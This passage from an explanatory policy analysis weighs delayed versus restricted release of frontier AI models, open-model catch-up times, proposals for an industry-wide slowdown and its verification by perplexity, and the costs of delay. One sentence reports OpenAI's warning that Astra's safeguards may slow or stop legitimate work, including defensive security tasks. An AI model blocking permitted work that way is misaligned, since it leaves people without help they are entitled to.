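| Further delay after the open model appears | None | 4 months |

The longer delay makes users wait four times as long for the developer's model but gains only twice as much time. During the last four months of that delay, anyone who wants to misuse the capability can use the open model, while cautious customers are still waiting for a version with safeguards.

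Restricted release can work better than a long delay. Suppose the developer gives trusted defenders full access at once and releases a safeguarded version to everyone else after two months. If the safeguards hold, attackers must wait for the open model in month 4, so defenders get the same four-month head start as with the eight-month delay, and other users get the model six months sooner. If the safeguards fail on the day of release, the head start shrinks to two months. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra's cyber features and Anthropic's separation of Mythos from Fable follow this logic.

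The example assumes that open developers make progress on their own. If they learn partly by training on the answers of released models, a delayed release slows them too. In the extreme case, where they can't start to catch up until the release, the open model would appear in month 6 with the shorter delay and month 12 with the longer one. The developer that delayed its release would then gain the full delay in either case. The actual effect is probably somewhere between these two extremes.

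Four months is also an average, and the gap can be much wider for the strongest models. In November, more than five months after Fable 5 came out, Zvi wrote that no open model had yet reached Fable's class. Closed rivals can catch up much faster, as Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon did when they overtook GPT-6 Astra. These rivals have their own safeguards, so they may add less to the risk of misuse, but a developer loses more by waiting when they catch up quickly.

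### An extra year or two

If the leading developers slowed down together, none of them would lose customers to the others by waiting. Amodei made this case in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and argued that pacing development could gain "an extra year or two". He called for embedded evaluators and for coordination across the industry and between countries.

One or two years is three to six times as long as Epoch's four-month gap. An agreement among the leading closed developers would therefore not be enough, unless open developers depend heavily on copying. The open developers, many of them in China, would have to slow down too, or governments would have to find a way to widen the gap. Even a few months could be useful if companies used them for specific repairs, as OpenAI did in August.

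Companies would also need a way to check that the others had slowed down. Zvi reports that OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has published its own models' progress on it. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely next words or word fragments. To compare models, companies would need to use the same test text and divide it into words and fragments in the same way. The proposed measure also covers only the first phase of training, when a model learns to predict text, so it would miss gains from the later reinforcement learning that OpenAI paused in August.

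Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, noting that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. His example shows that a company can delay a model without an agreement. It doesn't solve the catch-up problem, because rivals can still release their models while one company waits.

President Trump praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing" and does not want to impede an industry that is driving the economy and the stock market, according to CNBC. His view has some support so far, since OpenAI delayed Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 even though no law required it to. But companies don't always agree on when to stop. In mid-August, while OpenAI was holding back its largest run, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards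 in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Amodei called for a slower pace four weeks later.

Delaying a model's release also delays its benefits, including some for safety. During testing, Astra found two previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI then began reporting to the maintainers. If Anthropic had delayed its scanning tool by a few months, the serious flaw in curl could have gone unfixed for longer. Most other benefits still arrive eventually, but people are worse off while they wait for a medical discovery or use a business tool that works only half the time. OpenAI warns that even after release, Astra's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to hacking.

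The case for a delay is therefore strongest when the developer can name a danger, has a specific problem to fix, and is well ahead of anyone who would release the same capability without safeguards. OpenAI's August delay met the first two conditions and probably the third. A general slowdown of a year or two is harder to justify on these grounds because nobody can list in advance everything that needs fixing. Its supporters can reply that the incidents of 2026 surprised the companies themselves, so a developer that waits to identify a specific danger may not act until after the harm is done.

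A law could require companies to delay releases that they would not delay voluntarily. In September, two members of Congress introduced the first US bill to pause AI development, which Semafor called largely symbolic. According to Zvi, Amodei's second essay listed five things that AI legislation should include and described steps that Anthropic had already taken on its own. A law requiring delays would reduce the pressure on American companies to release first, but it would not by itself slow foreign developers of open models.
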